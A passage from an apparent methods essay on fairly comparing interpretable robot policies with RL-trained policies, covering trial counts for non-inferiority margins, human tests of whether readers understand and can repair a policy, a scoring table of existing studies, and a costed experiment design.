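The 1.96 sets a 2.5% limit on the chance that an explainable policy passes when it is worse by the full margin. The 0.84 gives a policy with the assumed success rate an 80% chance of passing, which is the experiment's power. If both policies succeed 90% of the time and the margin is 5 points, n = 7.85 × 0.18 / 0.0025 ≈ 565.

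| RL policy's true success | Explainable policy's true success | Margin | Trials for each policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 10 points | about 140 |
| 90% | 90% | 5 points | about 565 |
| 90% | 88% | 5 points | about 1,700 |
| 90% | 92% | 5 points | about 260 |
| 50% | 50% | 5 points | about 1,570 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of trials needed. If a policy is truly two points worse, showing that it is within the margin takes three times as many trials as it would if the two policies performed equally well.

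The TRI team ran 1,800 real-world trials in blind, randomized tests, with 50 for each task, policy and condition, which is far more than usual. Yet if two policies each succeeded in 45 of 50 trials, the confidence interval for their difference would still extend about 12 points either way, too wide to show that they match even within 10 points.

Testing both policies from the same starting positions can reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose each policy succeeds 90% of the time. If their results were unrelated, they would differ in 18% of matched pairs. But some positions are easy for both policies and others are hard for both, so the results may differ less often. If they differ in only 10% of pairs, 7.85 × 0.10 / 0.0025 ≈ 314 pairs are enough for the 5-point margin.

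Researchers can also check the results as they arrive, provided the test allows for it. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) introduced a test of this kind for successes and failures. The method that Snyder and colleagues developed also handles partial progress, and they report that it needs up to 70% fewer trials than conventional tests. It begins with an evidence score of 1. After each pair of trials, it multiplies the score by

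1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀),

where r₁ and r₀ are the results of the new and old policies, between 0 and 1, and ξ sets how strongly each result counts. If the new policy is no better, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. With ξ fixed at 0.5, each win multiplies the score by 1.5, so eight wins in a row would be enough.

This version tests whether a policy is better, but adding δ inside the brackets would turn it into a non-inferiority test. A tie would then multiply the score by slightly more than 1, as it should, since repeated ties are evidence that the explainable policy isn't much worse. The savings that Snyder and colleagues report may not apply to this version.

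All these numbers describe particular trained policies. The TRI team points out that its intervals leave out the randomness of training, so another run of the same method might do better or worse. Suppose the success rates of separate runs have a standard deviation of 5 points. With three runs per method, the interval for the difference between methods extends at least 8 points either way, however many trials each policy gets. Detecting a 5-point difference would take about 16 runs per method. A claim about "RL" or "decision trees" therefore needs many more training runs than a claim about two finished policies.

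Simulators make thousands of trials practical, but they can't replace tests on a real robot, where *ASPIRE*'s fixed assembly programs failed.

### Can anyone use the explanation?

Few studies of readable policies have tested them on human readers. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* supports its measures of computing time and size by citing user studies that found decision trees easier to understand than models built from equations. Those studies concerned classification models, but a reader of a policy also has to understand how one action leads to the next. Four tests would check more directly whether readers understand a policy.

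A fair comparison could test whether people who have read a policy's rules can predict its next action in a situation they haven't seen before. A control group would watch recordings of the same policy without seeing its rules, because some policies are easy to predict without understanding them, like the Ms. Pac-Man network that always took the same action. The best test situations are ones where the obvious guess is wrong. For example, the linear MountainCar policy pushes the car right even when it is rolling slowly left at the bottom of the valley.

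To test whether an explanation helps readers find faults, the organizers change one rule or number in the policy and ask readers to find the change. Some readers should receive an unchanged policy, because otherwise a reader could get a perfect score by reporting a fault every time. If 80% of readers find the fault with the explanation and 50% find it without, a test with about 40 readers in each group has an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

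**Repairing the fault.** Readers then correct the policy, and the organizers run it again to check that the fault is gone and everything else still works. The RL team should be allowed to repair its policy by retraining it. Amin and colleagues used RL to correct their shirt-folding VLA without anyone having to understand the network, but the repair took more than a thousand attempts. The explainable policy would have an advantage only if repairing it were faster or cheaper, or caused fewer side effects.

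Editing the explanation tests its faithfulness. If the explanation is a decision tree that controls the robot, editing it changes the policy. For reasoning written in words, the organizers should compare the effects of changing its meaning, rewording it without changing its meaning, and replacing it with gibberish. A reasonable pass mark would be that the robot follows the new meaning at least 90% of the time and behaves the same after the rewording. GraspVLA would meet the 90% requirement, but DeepThinkVLA would fail because it usually completed the original task even when its reasoning named the wrong objects.

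Two human studies described earlier cover parts of this list, though neither used planted faults. Qian and colleagues tested whether people could predict the next action. In the racing study by Zhu and colleagues, one participant who couldn't write code made a repair by reading the program's summary and getting a speed rule changed.

A reader who passes these tests may still understand only part of the policy. If an agent rewrites its program as it works, the organizers can show readers only the current version, so they should also ask readers to predict what the robot will do several steps later.

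### How existing studies score

The table applies these requirements to examples of four kinds of study: the 40,000 copied policies; the drone races of Song and colleagues; the tests of robot programs by Fu, Jia and their colleagues; and the VLAs that Amin, Xu and their colleagues improved with RL.

| Requirement | Copied trees | Drone racing | Code as policy | RL-trained VLAs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
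| Explainable policy against strong RL policy | Yes | Yes | No RL policy moving the arm | No explainable policy |
| Tasks neither side picked | Mostly, public benchmarks | No | Partly, public simulators | No |
| Same information and tools | Partly, object positions replace pixels in Atari | Mostly, same drone and physics model | Yes, between models and human experts | Mostly, same robot |
| Equal budgets and tuning | No, ready-made networks | Unclear, and later tuning helped MPC | No, the experts could debug first | Rarely, RL had extra practice |
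| Speed, worst cases, changed conditions | Mainly reward | Lap time, crashes, more realistic physics | Success, sometimes time and new layouts | Success and speed |
| Stated margin and enough trials | No margin, 100 episodes per policy | No margin, 50 simulated starts per test | No margin, 100 simulated or 5–10 real trials | No margin, often about 50 real attempts |
| Explanation tested on readers | No | No | No | No |

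Drone racing comes closest to a fair comparison of performance, because both sides flew the same drone and the researchers measured speed, crashes and performance under changed physics. But the comparison is weaker because one group chose the track and tuned all the controllers. The study of copied trees covers the most tasks. Its thresholds for a "solved" task work a little like a margin, though the threshold for HalfCheetah is very generous.

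Each of the two right-hand columns lacks one of the methods being compared. Running a readable program and an RL-trained VLA on the same robot and tasks could fill the gap.

### An experiment that could pass

In a fair comparison, an independent group would choose ten tasks for a cheap robot arm like the one in *VLA-REPLICA*. One team would write readable programs and another would train policies with RL. Both could use public pretrained models, the same cameras and the same ready-made functions. For each task, each team would prepare its policy from scratch four times, with at most 2.5 hours of robot practice each time. That limit is the upper end of what Luo and colleagues needed. The programs would stay fixed during the test so that people could read the whole policy.

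Each finished policy then attempts 24 unseen scenes, half of them with changed objects or positions. Each attempt has a five-minute limit, which includes resetting the scene. Each side makes 960 attempts, in matched pairs and random order, and the scorers don't know which policy is running. If both sides average 90% success and repeated preparations for the same task have a standard deviation of 5 points, the comparison has about 80% power for a 5-point margin on the average success rate. If both sides averaged 50%, the chance of passing would be only about one in two, so a pilot should check that the tasks are hard but manageable.

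A policy could still have a good average while failing completely on one task. Requiring the full statistical test on every task would take far more trials, because ten separate tests with 80% power would all succeed only about 11% of the time. A rule that needs fewer trials is to test the average and also reject any policy that falls more than 20 points behind on a single task. The explainable policy should also achieve at least 80% of the RL policy's throughput.

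Eighty readers test the explanations. All of them see the recordings, and half also see the programs. The programs pass if readers who see them predict actions correctly and find planted faults significantly more often than the others, and if most of their repairs work when the robot runs again.

Apart from the robot kit, the prices in this budget are rough assumptions:

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
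|---|---|---|
| Four robot kits | 4 × $1,050 | $4,200 |
| Supervised practice | 80 preparations × 2.5 hours × $50 | $10,000 |
| Test attempts | 1,920 × 5 minutes at $50 an hour | $8,000 |
| Computing and model calls | $10,000 for each team | $20,000 |
| Engineers | 2 teams × 3 person-months × $15,000 | $90,000 |
| Independent organizers | 3 person-months × $15,000 | $45,000 |
| Readers | 80 × 2 hours × $50 | $8,000 |
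| **Total** | | **$185,200** |

A coding agent that rewrites its program during the task would take longer to test. If each attempt took 21.6 minutes and cost $11.69 in model calls, the averages for the pyramid task, 960 attempts would take about 346 hours and cost about $11,200. Precise assembly would also need a better arm than the one in the $1,050 kit. Still, nearly three-quarters of the budget goes to engineers and organizers, and the 1,920 test attempts account for about 4%.
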